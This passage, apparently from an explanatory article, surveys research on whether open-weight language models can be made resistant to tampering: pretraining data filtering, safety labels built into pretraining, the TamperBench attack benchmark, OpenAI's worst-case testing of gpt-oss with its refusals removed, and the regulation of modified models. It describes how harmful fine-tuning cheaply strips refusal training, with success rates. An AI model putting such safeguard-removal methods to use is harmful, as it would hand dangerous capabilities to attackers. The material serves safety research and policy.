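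OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount from several other biology datasets. gpt-oss was still about as capable in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This suggests that partial filtering achieves little, but it doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* results, because halving the material on a subject leaves plenty to learn from.

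### Why filtering can't replace refusal training

An attacker has to put more back into a model whose knowledge was removed than into one trained to refuse. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so later training only has to break the connection between recognising a harmful request and declining it, which ten examples can do. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to supply the facts, and learning some of them doesn't give the model the rest, just as knowing one politician's birthday doesn't reveal another's.

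Many unwanted behaviours, such as writing insults or agreeing with a mistaken user, don't depend on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. They tested one such model themselves and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

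On that account, filtering could support refusal on a few technical subjects but couldn't prevent sycophancy, since people agree with one another in every kind of text. It could make hallucination worse, because a model that knows less about a subject has more opportunities to invent an answer unless it has learned to abstain.

Even dangerous facts can be hard to separate from useful ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, showed this with small models trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as a legitimate warning, but treated telling a user which drug causes heart failure as harmful. They removed every harmful sentence from the training data, then trained the model to refuse such requests. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the model still answered 43% of them, because it had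 inferred the answers from the warnings. Removing the warnings as well brought that rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

### Building safety judgements into pretraining

Li and colleagues tried to teach the model safety from the start of training. They divided pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one "safe" or "unsafe". They inserted the label after the passage, and followed every "unsafe" label with a marker that ends the text. A model trained on these documents learns to judge whether what it has just written is safe and to stop if it isn't. Later instruction training used the same format.

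They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens prepared in this way. It kept its general abilities and resisted jailbreaks better than an ordinary model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, its attack success rate was 7%, compared with more than 75% for the ordinary model. Adding the labels only in post-training worked less well, and harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the effect.

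These results depend on the developer still controlling the model. In the experiments, the developer mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and started each answer with the marker that introduces a safety judgement. Without these two measures, attack success rose from 0% to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The method could therefore help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it gives open-weight models little protection against deliberate attacks.

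Labelling the data also takes a fair amount of computing relative to training a small model. The classifier has 600 million parameters and uses 2 operations per parameter per token, so reading the whole pretraining set takes about 12% as much computing as training the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The share would be much smaller for a large model.

### Measuring tamper resistance

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it against a weak attack. Changing the attack's learning rate or data is sometimes enough to break the defence. Papers have also used such different attacks that their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test that searches for the most damaging version of each attack.

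The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Two use harmless data, as a well-meaning company might. Six use harmful data, including examples in other languages and examples written like jailbreaks. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For every combination of model and attack, a program tries 40 settings. A judge model then scores the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

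The program keeps the most harmful result in which the model has lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, attacks such as full fine-tuning could lower Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state may agree to harmful requests without being able to give useful help.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and at least one attack pushed each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Harmful fine-tuning in the style of a jailbreak was usually the most effective, averaging 0.84, but plain LoRA fine-tuning was nearly as effective at 0.81. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller experiment with 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

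Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case score, from 0.88 to 0.76, and an attacker could still largely remove its safeguard. TAR also reduced accuracy on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before anyone had attacked the model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

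The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the level in the undefended Llama and Qwen chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9% but still failed to prevent most of the harm.

The defences did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning the settings of one defence, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a company whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, as freezing a model's lower layers sometimes does. Harmfulness scores were still at least 0.82 after full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, even with the tuned defences.

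TamperBench measures refusal, and the published results don't cover models with filtered pretraining data. There is no comparable test of whether someone can undo training for abstention or against sycophancy. People have less reason to remove these behaviours deliberately, so accidental loss is probably the greater concern.

### Testing the worst case before release

If an attacker can remove any refusal training, a developer can instead test what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools.

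They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately in cybersecurity. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability.

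The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly better than the best open-weight models on some biology tests and about equal on others. In tests by SecureBio, an independent non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to existing risks, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

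The comparison probably overstates the added risk, because the researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same harmful training. But the result also depends on the attacks they tried, and someone with better data or methods might make the model more capable of harm.

Few developers report testing their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that leading developers had done so thoroughly. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most popular language model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss reported tests of altered versions. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release that had reported such tests. Some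 developers may have run tests without publishing them.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, give this as an example of staged release, but they don't say whether anyone tested versions with the safeguards removed.

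### The policy debate

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the developer has to find any dangers before release. The developer of a hosted model can restrict access while fixing a problem discovered later. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and requiring tests with harmful fine-tuning before release. They also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They cite research suggesting that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with scale, which makes this testing more important for larger models.

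The case for open weights is that they offer benefits hosted models can't fully provide. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study how a model works, and nearly all the experiments on where refusal is represented inside a model depended on access to its weights. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and a community can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. Security teams can use open models for defence. Wide access also keeps a handful of companies from controlling AI.

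Supporters of openness also argue that only the risk a release adds should count against it. If an attacker can already get the same help from a search engine or an existing model, withholding another model prevents little harm and still deprives legitimate users of its benefits. On this view, a test of what an altered model can do is incomplete without a comparison with those alternatives.

The gpt-oss study did both, so the two positions are compatible in practice. The harder disagreement is over what to compare a new model with. Once a company publishes a model, it becomes one of the existing tools that the next release is compared with. Small increases in danger could therefore add up to a large one even if every comparison looks reassuring, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. Also comparing new models with a fixed level of danger would reveal the accumulation, but people would first have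 to agree on that level.

Testing also costs money, and a requirement that OpenAI can easily meet might stop a university from publishing anything. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive tests for models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for models well below that level. This seems sensible, since a weak model is still fairly weak without its refusals.

Rules for developers leave open who is responsible for a model that someone else has altered. Under the EU's AI Act, a person or company that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider, with a provider's duties. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use the amount of computing used for the modification as the indicator, with a threshold of one third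 of the computing used to train the original model.

Small fine-tuning jobs use far less compute than that. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, a third of the training compute is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly two million times as much as the five-minute DPO run on 2,000 pairs. Even the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 1/600 of the threshold for the model it targeted. The threshold exempts thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes from a provider's obligations. But compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety, and someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars stays far below the threshold.
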